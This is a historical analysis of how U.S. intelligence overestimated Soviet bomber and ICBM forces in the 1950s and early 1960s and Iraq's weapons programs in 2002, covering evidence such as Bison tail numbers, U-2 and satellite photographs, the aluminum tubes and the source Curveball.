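| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Bisons | Bears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | mid-1959 | about 100 | none given | none given |
| May 1955 | mid-1959 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| March 1956 | mid-1959 | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| January 1957 | mid-1960 | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| 1957, later estimate | 1960 | not separated | not separated | 400 to 600 |
| 1958 | 1960 | not separated | not separated | 100 to 200 |

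The last two forecasts include tankers, although the Air Force insisted that the 1957 figures covered bombers alone. According to the CIA history, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service as bombers. Other counts of Bisons go up to 125, including prototypes. By any of these counts, the January 1957 forecast was more than three times the actual number.

By then the agencies' own figures should have made them suspicious. They had estimated that Soviet units held about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears at the start of 1956. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957) gave the same numbers for October. Despite finding no growth in nine months, the agencies now expected 500 Bisons by mid-1960, up from their 1955 forecast of 400.

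The Army's intelligence chief dissented in a footnote. To reach 500, the Soviets would have to add more than ten Bisons a month, but the evidence pointed to two or three. He proposed a range of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears. Even his lowest figures were too high, but his range showed readers how much the forecast depended on a production increase that nobody had yet seen.

### Tail numbers

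The CIA had no authority to analyze foreign armed forces, which was the military services' job. But it did study the Soviet economy. Ed Proctor, who led that work, obtained the bomber data by offering to calculate Soviet defense spending. His analysts knew from other industries that factory markings can show when and in what order goods were made.

American attachés had photographed Bisons near the Fili factory with long lenses, and analysts could read the tail numbers in some of the pictures. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave dates of manufacture. Planes 24 and 31 were built about as far apart in time as planes 22 and 24, which left little time to build six more in between. The analysts concluded that Fili made Bisons in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so its estimate of output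 was about double what it should have been.

The Air Force replied that the sample was too small, and that missing numbers could not outweigh the floor space, the air display and what everyone believed about Soviet aims. A calculation shows how large a sample the CIA needed. If the batches had contained ten planes, each photographed plane's number would have had an even chance of ending in a digit from 0 to 4. All the numbers would end that way by luck one time in 16 with four planes, but only about one time in 1,000 with ten. The objection about sample size was therefore reasonable if the CIA had a handful of photographs but weak if it had a dozen, provided that the attachés had photographed planes more or less at random.

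Both sides of the dispute had something to gain. A large Soviet bomber force would justify a large American one and a bigger share of the defense budget for the Air Force. The Army, which competed for the same budget, sided with the CIA's economists. In Kaplan's account, the economists were eager to gain a role in estimating Soviet nuclear forces. None of this proves that anyone deliberately skewed an estimate. Verrier's *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* dates the first American overestimates to the early 1940s, well before the dispute over the Bison.

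CIA director Allen Dulles hesitated to overrule the Air Force, which supplied nearly all the data, and Proctor's staff had hardly studied airplanes before. Doing so would also have required Dulles to admit that the estimates he had been endorsing were wrong.

### The Senate hearings

The alarm became public almost at once. In May 1955 the magazine *Aviation Week* accused senior civilian officials of hiding what had flown over Moscow, according to the press report *New Russian Planes* (Papers Past). Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, held three months of hearings on airpower in 1956. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be the stronger side from 1958 and might therefore feel it should attack.

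Symington's subcommittee found that the United States had too few modern long-range jet bombers and no program to build enough, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings* recounts. It also complained that officials tended to ignore or underestimate Soviet military progress, although the official forecast of Soviet bombers at the time was several times too high. Congress voted the Air Force more money for bombers than President Eisenhower had requested.

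### What the U-2 photographs settled

The U-2, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, made its first flight over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *U-2 Mission*. Within a week the CIA had photographs of nine long-range bomber bases in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. None showed a Bison, though the Air Force had claimed that almost 100 existed. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says the photographs ended the controversy and allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s.

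The U-2 photographs did not show that the Soviets had stopped making long-range bombers, as the Cold War Museum's *Seeking Answers* points out, and they covered only part of the force. The agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 27 home bases, so the U-2 had photographed at most a third of them. If the Soviets had kept 100 Bisons at four of those bases, photographing nine bases at random would have missed all the Bisons about one time in six. The pictures made the Air Force's claim unlikely, but they did not show how many bombers the Soviets planned to build by 1960, which explains how, six months later, the agencies could forecast 500 Bisons.

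Secrecy slowed the correction further. The CIA's security office admitted only a few people to the room where it kept the photographs and barred their use in CIA publications. Many analysts who worked on Soviet forces never saw the photographs. When the CIA issued lower production figures in November 1956, it could not reveal their source. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more funding, or that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money.

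New evidence also seemed to support the high forecast. In 1957 the agencies learned that the Soviets were developing a way to refuel bombers in flight, which made an intercontinental force look more plausible. Parades no longer gave either side much evidence. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) reported ten Bisons and nine Bears over Red Square that spring. Observers had also seen ten Bisons in rehearsals two years earlier.

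Later in 1957 the agencies lowered their forecast for 1960 to between 400 and 600 heavy bombers and tankers. The Army and the Joint Staff thought this was still too high, while the Navy favored the lower end. In 1958 the agencies cut the forecast to between 100 and 200. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, an internal White House comparison of the two estimates, records the new explanation that the Soviets had probably decided "within the last year or so" against a rapid buildup of their existing heavy bombers.

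### The Soviet preference for missiles

The Soviet leaders had chosen to concentrate on intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. They had apparently never been satisfied with the Bison, which fell short of its intended range. The Soviet air force also had little tradition of long-range bombing and had put more effort into medium bombers for use in Europe and Asia. American analysts could see that preference in their own estimates, in which the number of Badgers, the main Soviet medium jet bomber, rose from 310 to 585 during the first nine months of 1956, while the number of heavy bombers stayed the same.

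In March 1956 the agencies warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles, but judged that Soviet leaders would have to rely mainly on bombers until at least 1959. In January 1957 they thought it unlikely that the Soviets would cut back heavy bombers before building a substantial ICBM force, which the agencies did not expect by mid-1960. They overlooked the possibility that Soviet leaders would wait for better missiles and manage for several years without a large intercontinental force of bombers or missiles.

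The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, on a rocket designed as an ICBM. Kaplan argues that the launch let the agencies abandon the bomber forecast while still believing that the Soviets wanted a huge force aimed at the United States. In his account, the Air Force simply replaced its forecast of 500 bombers with one of 500 missiles.

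## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies issued a special National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which defined a "substantial" Soviet force as 500 ICBMs with trained crews at finished launch sites. The agencies chose this number themselves and never had evidence of 500 Soviet missiles. They called the definition arbitrary, then estimated how soon the Soviet Union could meet it.

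In 1957, US intelligence analysts expected the first ten Soviet ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought that 500 could be ready two or at most three years later. They had previously not expected the first missiles before 1960 or 1961, according to the CIA briefing *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957). In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

| Date of estimate | What the agencies estimated | What the Soviet Union had |
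|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 4 launchers in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time | 4 in mid-1961 |

The figures for the actual Soviet arsenal come from a history by CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint.

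Accounts differ on when the December 1957 forecast expected the Soviets to have 500 missiles. Howard Stoertz, who worked in the office that produced the estimates, later gave mid-1960 to mid-1961, which is two years after the forecast's dates for the first ten, mid-1958 to mid-1959. Adding three years to mid-1959 gives mid-1962. Kaplan gives the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviets hurried, but he is describing an estimate from November 1957.

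The agencies had said only that the Soviet Union could build 500 missiles, but readers had good reason to take 500 as a prediction, because the agencies also wrote that it would seek a substantial force "as rapidly as possible". The direct evidence for a Soviet ICBM was four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam, in Central Asia. Two of those rockets had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief thought the other two had mainly been rehearsals for the satellite launches, and that the Soviets had not yet begun to test a specific ICBM.

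### Firm evidence on tests, little on deployment

In February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted National Intelligence Estimates, described the analysts' difficulty in a draft briefing for the CIA's director. The draft survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

Kent was confident that the United States had detected virtually every successful Soviet ICBM and space launch. Radar in Turkey tracked missiles, listening stations recorded the signals they sent back in flight, and U-2 planes had photographed the test range. Analysts could work out the missile's range, its guidance system and the likely weight of its nose cone. Kent wrote that they were on "reasonably firm ground" about testing and performance, but that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers at all, but the ICBM was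 the one threat the United States could not answer, so "we do not have the option whether or not to talk in numbers".

Kent's argument explains why the agencies gave a number, but not why it was so large. Analysts had reached it with the methods they had used for bombers. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (State Department), the NIE of February 1960, they calculated that Soviet planners would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to destroy the bases of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American bomber force. They saw no sign of the crash program this would take, so they estimated 140 to 200. By August 1960, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (State Department), they conceded that the results of such calculations varied too much to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals.

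An annex to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (CIA, 1961), the NIE of June 1961, also gives an input-based estimate. According to the annex, one large factory could build 10 to 15 missiles a month at its peak. After subtracting missiles for tests and space launches, that left 125 to 200 for military use by mid-1961. Analysts had been unable to identify the factory.

### The missing launch sites

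The first sign of trouble with the forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1959 or 1960 was a shortage of tests. By the summer of 1958 the Soviet Union had test-fired only six ICBMs and then paused. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, noticed the mismatch because in Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready. He concluded that CIA staff were undercounting the tests and misleading their director, Allen Dulles, and he took the charge to Senator Symington.

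Dulles ordered an inquiry, which found no extra tests. Lanphier's sources may also have counted shorter-range missiles. Over the following months, Dulles's staff reluctantly decided that the forecast was wrong. Lanphier was right that the number of tests didn't match the forecast, but he doubted the radar count rather than the forecast, which was based on assumptions.

No one could find launch sites either. In 1960 an interagency group checked about 95 suspected locations and confirmed only the test range. Analysts pointed out that U-2 planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. According to Stoertz, they decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment".

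This is logically correct, and the analysts had practical reasons for caution. The Soviets moved missile equipment at night and gave missile crews disguised addresses for their telegrams. The agencies had often taken a year or two to learn enough about earlier Soviet programs, such as airfields and antiaircraft missiles, to judge their scale.

But the failed search was much stronger evidence against the forecast 140 to 200 launchers than against a handful, because such a large force would have been hard to hide. The missile was so bulky that it could probably travel long distances only by rail, so its launch sites had to be near railroads. Analysts thought a typical site would have four or six launchers and that hundreds of men would work there for much of the 18 to 24 months it took to build. The forecast force would have filled between 23 and 50 sites, while the actual force of four launchers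 could have fit into one. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's research on missiles, calculated that a force of 500 on the forecast schedule might have required as many as 500,000 construction workers.

The Army's intelligence chief made a similar argument in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. Much of the direct evidence was negative, he wrote, and rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". SAC's intelligence officers took the opposite view. According to Kaplan, they gave briefings meant to prove that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries, a theory that a failure to find missiles could not disprove.

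By the spring of 1961, the CIA acknowledged in briefing notes that a "rigid interpretation of the evidence" could lead to an estimate of fewer than 50 Soviet launchers. The agency still estimated 50 to 100.

### A small force and a large bluff

The missile in the tests, which Americans called the SS-6, worked well as a rocket but was awkward to use as a weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and used very cold liquid propellant, which crews could not keep in the missile for long. Each missile needed propellant from at least five large rail tank cars, as well as guidance equipment on the ground. The Soviets were already developing two replacements. One of them, the SS-7, was smaller and used propellant that could stay in the missile.

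American analysts later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and wait for the newer missiles. At the time, the analysts were misled by continued tests of the SS-6, which flew reliably and also launched Soviet satellites. A successful test proves that a missile works, but not that a government has ordered hundreds, much as an AI demonstration does not show how widely the system is used. But a 1961 paper published by the State Department acknowledged that the intelligence agencies had assumed a fairly steady buildup of first-generation missiles.

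The bomber gap should have made the intelligence agencies more careful. When a bomber disappointed them, Soviet leaders had chosen not to build many, but the agencies gave little weight to the chance that they would do the same with an awkward first missile.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted to hide how small the force was. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs. That June, Inlow and Ed Proctor, who had led the CIA's work on bomber production, accepted the claim as fact in a paper on Soviet missile statements.

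The Americans had some grounds for believing Khrushchev. The Soviets had truthfully announced their first ICBM test in August 1957, and the CIA noted in its estimate that December that such statements usually had some basis in fact. *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (State Department), an NIE from 1960, explained that the pace and success of the 1959 tests also made his claim plausible. Because the Soviets had told the truth about their tests, Khrushchev could more easily mislead the Americans about production.

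Stalin had kept a real bomb secret so that the United States would not speed up its own program. Khrushchev instead advertised missiles he did not have, after Sputnik and the first ICBM test had already led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programs. The missile gap favored the United States by 1961 at the latest, and probably by 1959.

### High and low estimates

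The agencies drew very different numbers from the same evidence. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate.

| Agency | August 1960 forecast of launchers in mid-1963 | June 1961 estimate of launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 700 | at least 120 |
| State Department | 400 to 700 | 75 to 125 |
| CIA | 400 | 50 to 100 |
| Army and Navy | 200 | "a few" |
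| Actual number | 91 | 4 |

The Air Force began from its intelligence chief's belief that the Soviets wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not stop at a force large enough to deter an attack. The other agencies thought the Soviets would settle for less. As in the bomber dispute, the Air Force also had a financial interest in a large Soviet force.

The Army and Navy had the opposite interest, and Kaplan reports that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their low figures seriously. The head of Navy intelligence had also doubted for years after 1949 that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb at all, and the Navy went on estimating that the Soviets had far less bomb material than other agencies believed. Its low missile figures could therefore have been right only because it habitually guessed low.

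The Army's case was stronger because others could check its argument. Kaplan dates the two services' forecast of about 50 missiles for mid-1961 to February 1960, but that month's NIE gives their forecast as about 140 launchers. They lowered it to about 50 in August, after six months of searching for launch sites had found nothing.

British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM program more accurately than American analysts did, although both had much the same raw intelligence. *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) reports that Britain had access to data from American long-range radars in Turkey and the Aleutian Islands. The difference therefore came largely from what the analysts assumed about the Soviet program.

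For most of the period, British analysts did relatively poorly at assessing Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Britain but not the United States. O'Daly finds that the British government canceled its Blue Streak missile using intelligence that later proved inaccurate.

### The gap becomes public

Public alarm began before the December 1957 estimate. In November the Gaither committee, a panel of private experts advising President Eisenhower, warned in a report that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy SAC's bombers on the ground. Symington pressed Eisenhower to publish the report.

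In 1959 the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The change was reasonable, but it looked suspicious at the start of an election year. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, replied that the agencies also had new evidence.

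Many critics did not know that the agencies disagreed. Symington and most other Democrats in the Senate had heard only the Air Force's figures, so officials who denied the gap seemed to them dishonest or deluded. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending National Intelligence Estimates to contractors, and RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, received its estimates from the Air Force. RAND's analysts tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviets would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500. They thought this was cautious, and did not know that some agencies were forecasting 50.

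Senator John F. Kennedy and other Democrats supported the Air Force's case, and the columnist Joseph Alsop promoted the missile gap in the press. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the gap influenced the very close 1960 election that made Kennedy president. The estimates gave a range of figures, and as the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out, anyone with a political motive can stress the highest or lowest number in a range.

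Eisenhower doubted the gap existed but would not explain why. He had asked an aide, Andrew Goodpaster, what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned that much of that forecast had been assumption. When Symington brought him Lanphier's charges in August 1958, Eisenhower answered that Symington's sources in Air Force intelligence could not know everything senior officials knew. He did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey.

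Revealing the U-2 might not have ended the argument, since the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because the Soviets objected to them and he hoped for an arms control agreement. The pause delayed evidence that might have supported him.

In a 1968 paper for the CIA's leadership, Stoertz argued that the NIEs had "contributed to" the missile gap crisis but "did not cause it". He attributed the crisis to the Soviet successes of 1957 and to public comparisons between forecasts of Soviet missiles and American plans. The agencies had neither made those comparisons nor published their estimates.

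The order of events supports Stoertz's account of the alarm, since Sputnik and the Gaither report both came before the December 1957 estimate. But the size of the gap depended on the official estimate of Soviet missiles, which came from the NIEs. The United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961, a comfortable lead over the 10 to 25 Soviet launchers in the later estimate but a dangerous shortfall against 140 to 200. Without the NIEs, critics would still have had the Air Force's figures, but not the intelligence agencies' agreed judgment to back them up. Stoertz had worked on Soviet estimates at the time, so he was also defending his own office. He is right if he means that the estimates were not the only cause, but they did more to create the gap than "contributed" suggests.

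### Corona and Penkovsky

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was due to photograph Plesetsk, in northern Russia, the only place outside the test range where they deployed the SS-6. The incident ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

In August the CIA's secret Corona satellite program succeeded on its fourteenth attempt. That one mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp, but the wide coverage mattered more because analysts had to examine almost every possible launch site to show that the Soviets had few. By the summer of 1961 they could see that the suspected sites either had nothing to do with ICBMs or were still in early construction.

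An accident had given analysts a clue about the replacement missiles. In October 1960 an SS-7 exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow radio announced that the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, had died in an air crash. American analysts gradually worked out what had happened, partly from an unusual number of flights to the test range. Test launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a new missile, which made it easier to believe they had built few of the old one.

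Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had also contacted the CIA and the British in August 1960. At meetings the following spring, he told them that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM program when the program was practically nonexistent. He added that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

A footnote in the June 1961 NIE included a similar report, probably from Penkovsky, that talk of "hundreds" of ICBMs was idle, but the CIA kept its estimate at 50 to 100. Some caution about a new agent was sensible, since a rival can send a false one. Satellite photographs later gave analysts an independent check on his account. He could also tell them that the boasts were deliberate, which no photograph could show.

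On 21 September 1961, the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, State Department, 1961). Four days later Alsop, who had done much to publicize the gap, reported the new figures in *The Washington Post*. The Air Force dissented again, predicting that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 until the newer missiles were ready. In the following years the agencies erred in the other direction. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their 1960s forecasts failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American missile force.

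## Iraq's weapons programs, 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. The United States and its allies invaded five months later, and searchers found only some chemical munitions left over from before 1991. President Bush appointed a commission on weapons of mass destruction (WMD), led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to explain the mistake. The WMD Commission told him in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 1990 the agencies had made the opposite mistake and underestimated Iraq's weapons programs.

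### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990 US analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program to build one. After the Gulf War of early 1991, defectors and other sources revealed a large program that had been trying several ways of enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that can fuel a bomb). According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, the agencies concluded that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

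Iraq then tried to hide what remained. Hussein Kamil, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran the country's weapons industry and had documents and equipment moved around to keep them from inspectors. After he defected in 1995, Iraq released a mass of papers showing that the agencies had also underestimated its biological weapons program. Before the war they had estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent, but Iraq now admitted to 30,165 liters.

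Analysts reasonably concluded from this that Iraq was good at hiding weapons and that a lack of evidence should not reassure them. But nearly everything they discovered during the 1990s concerned weapons Iraq had made before 1991. In 1998, for example, American tests found traces of the nerve agent VX on fragments of an old Iraqi warhead. This proved that Iraq had lied about its past, but analysts also took it as a sign of what Iraq was doing at the time.

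The intelligence agencies remained fairly cautious for several years. In 1997 they thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but could not tell whether that period had already begun. Inspectors left Iraq at the end of 1998, after Saddam blocked their work. Two years later the agencies still saw no major steps toward a new nuclear program. But by 2002, the National Intelligence Council later wrote, analysts worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991".

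### The October 2002 estimate

Until 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate devoted to Iraq's WMD programs, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. Committee members requested one in September 2002, while Congress was debating war. The agencies finished it in about three weeks, holding one long meeting instead of the usual several.

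The table compares the main judgments of the National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) with what investigators found after the invasion.

| Weapons | Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence | Postwar finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq had restarted its program and was likely to have a bomb by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq ended the program in 1991 |
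| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons, and most parts of its program were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War | High | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992 |
| Chemical | Iraq had chemical weapons, probably 100 to 500 metric tons of agent, and was making more | High that Iraq had the weapons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 and did not resume production |
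| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that could fly farther than the UN limit of 150 kilometers | High | Correct |

The agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use these weapons and whether he might share them with al-Qaeda.

The agencies judged that Iraq could have a nuclear weapon within several months to a year if it bought enough bomb material abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to enrich uranium itself. They considered 2005 to 2007 possible but much less likely, since Iraq would need to obtain suitable equipment in 2002 and have everything else in place.

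The agencies seem to have reached the dates 2007 to 2009 by counting their old figure of five to seven years from 2002, the year of the estimate. Most of them also thought that Iraq had restarted its program around December 1998, and counting from then would have given a bomb between late 2003 and late 2005. They attributed the later dates to Iraq's inexperience with enrichment plants and its trouble buying equipment. As with the first Soviet reactor, the forecast depended on an unknown starting date, but in this case Iraq had not restarted its program at all.

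The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. It thought Saddam still wanted a bomb, but it saw no "compelling case" that he was making a comprehensive effort to build one, and it refused to predict when Iraq would finish work that the bureau could not see happening. The Department of Energy agreed with the majority that the program had restarted, but rejected the main evidence for this. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought Iraq's small drones were probably for reconnaissance and doubted that they were designed mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

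### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and they soon obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed inside a tube called a rotor. The spinning pushes the heavier isotope outward and leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in the lighter isotope, which a bomb needs. Thousands of centrifuges working together can produce bomb material.

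The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq wanted the tubes as casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter artillery rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, as did the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors had worked in Iraq. The Defense Intelligence Agency and two other agencies sided with the CIA. All sides accepted that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, but they disagreed about whether Iraq had bought them for that purpose.

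| Feature | Case for centrifuges | Case for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for a rotor | Iraq already used it in the Nasser 81, and at least 14 other countries used it in rockets |
| Size | Similar to some old centrifuge designs | Identical to the Nasser 81 casing, including the thickness of the walls |
| Precision | Seemed excessive for a rocket | Looser than Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision |
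| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

The size of the tubes Iraq ordered was the strongest evidence that they were meant for rockets. They exactly matched the rocket casings Iraq had described to the IAEA in 1996 and were poorly suited to centrifuges, which would have been an odd coincidence if Iraq had wanted them for rotors.

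Iraq might have chosen the rocket's dimensions to disguise tubes meant for centrifuges, and the CIA told policymakers that the rockets were probably a cover story. But tests at the Oak Ridge laboratory indicated that a centrifuge made from these tubes would do only a fifth to a quarter of the enrichment work of a prototype that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make material for one bomb a year. After the 2003 war, Jafar Diya Jafar, who had led Iraq's enrichment program, pointed out that pretending to buy rocket parts would have helped little, because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

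The CIA reasonably answered the objection about efficiency by saying that a country under sanctions builds what it can. The only centrifuges Iraq had built without much foreign help were old designs with thick aluminum rotors. But Iraq was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, more than any country seeking a bomb had ever run, according to the Department of Energy. The State Department's intelligence bureau also thought the size of the order fitted rockets better, and noticed that the Iraqis were doing unusually little to keep the purchase secret.

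The CIA's confidence came partly from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts, who were used to studying Soviet weapons, did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81 rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001.

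A CIA officer suggested a simple check, which was to find out the exact specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser 81. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea as unnecessary because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It did pay contractors to spin the tubes at high speed, and it argued with the Department of Energy over the results. Even a clear success in those tests would have shown only that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, which nobody disputed.

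The CIA had reason to be puzzled by the tubes' precision. Just before the war, Iraq was accepting cruder, locally made tubes for the same rockets, so it is not obvious why it kept trying to buy better ones abroad. Postwar investigators concluded that Iraqi engineers had been under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets. The engineers had no time to study the problem and were afraid of their boss, so they tightened the specifications and hoped that would help.

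The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence, so it had much less evidence when it agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to reassemble former nuclear staff, and reports that it had sought uranium in Africa. The reports about Niger came from forged documents, one of which referred to a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. American officials had copies by October 2002, and IAEA inspectors spotted the forgery as soon as they examined the papers in early 2003.

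### Curveball

The judgment on biological weapons rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in trailers, which it could move to avoid inspectors. That service passed his account to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

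No American agency had checked whether he was reliable. The foreign service refused to let Americans question him and claimed that he did not speak English. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence branch regarded itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge his credibility. The analysts could judge only whether his story made sense. The story was detailed and technically sound, and American contractors built working equipment to his design, which proved that such a trailer was possible but not that Iraq had one.

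The agencies nevertheless grew more certain about Iraq's biological program. In December 2000 they wrote that one credible source "suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, but they could not confirm this. By October 2001 CIA analysts wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile plants.

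In the estimate, the agencies cited several sources for the mobile plants: Curveball and three others, who had each supplied a single report. One of the three later retracted his story. Another came from an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts kept using it. The agency later began attaching fabrication warnings to the original reports. The estimate also described Curveball as "credible", but the agencies seem to have meant only that his claims were technically plausible.

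There had been several warnings about him:

- In May 2000 an American official who met him found that he spoke excellent English and appeared to have a bad hangover.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took.
- In April 2002 another foreign service, while inclined to believe much of his account, told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.
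- That fall a representative of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he was "crazy" and might be making things up.

The division chief told colleagues but thought the matter was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. At a meeting in December, a senior officer from his division argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. She said the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. A CIA biological weapons analyst defended Curveball because his account was detailed and technically accurate. The official who had called the meeting sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the expert on the case.

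On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council. Powell had spent days removing doubtful material, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. The division chief says he warned Tenet and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin. McLaughlin does not remember this, and Tenet says he and the chief did not discuss Curveball. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, but could not tell how detailed they were. It found that criticism of Curveball grew milder when CIA staff put it in writing or passed it to a superior.

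After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. He had also described a 1998 accident that he said killed 12 workers, but he was not in Iraq at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. It suspected that he had invented the story to win asylum.

### Tanker trucks and the chemical estimate

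Curveball's reports influenced the chemical judgment too. One senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a program. Then they reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones as well.

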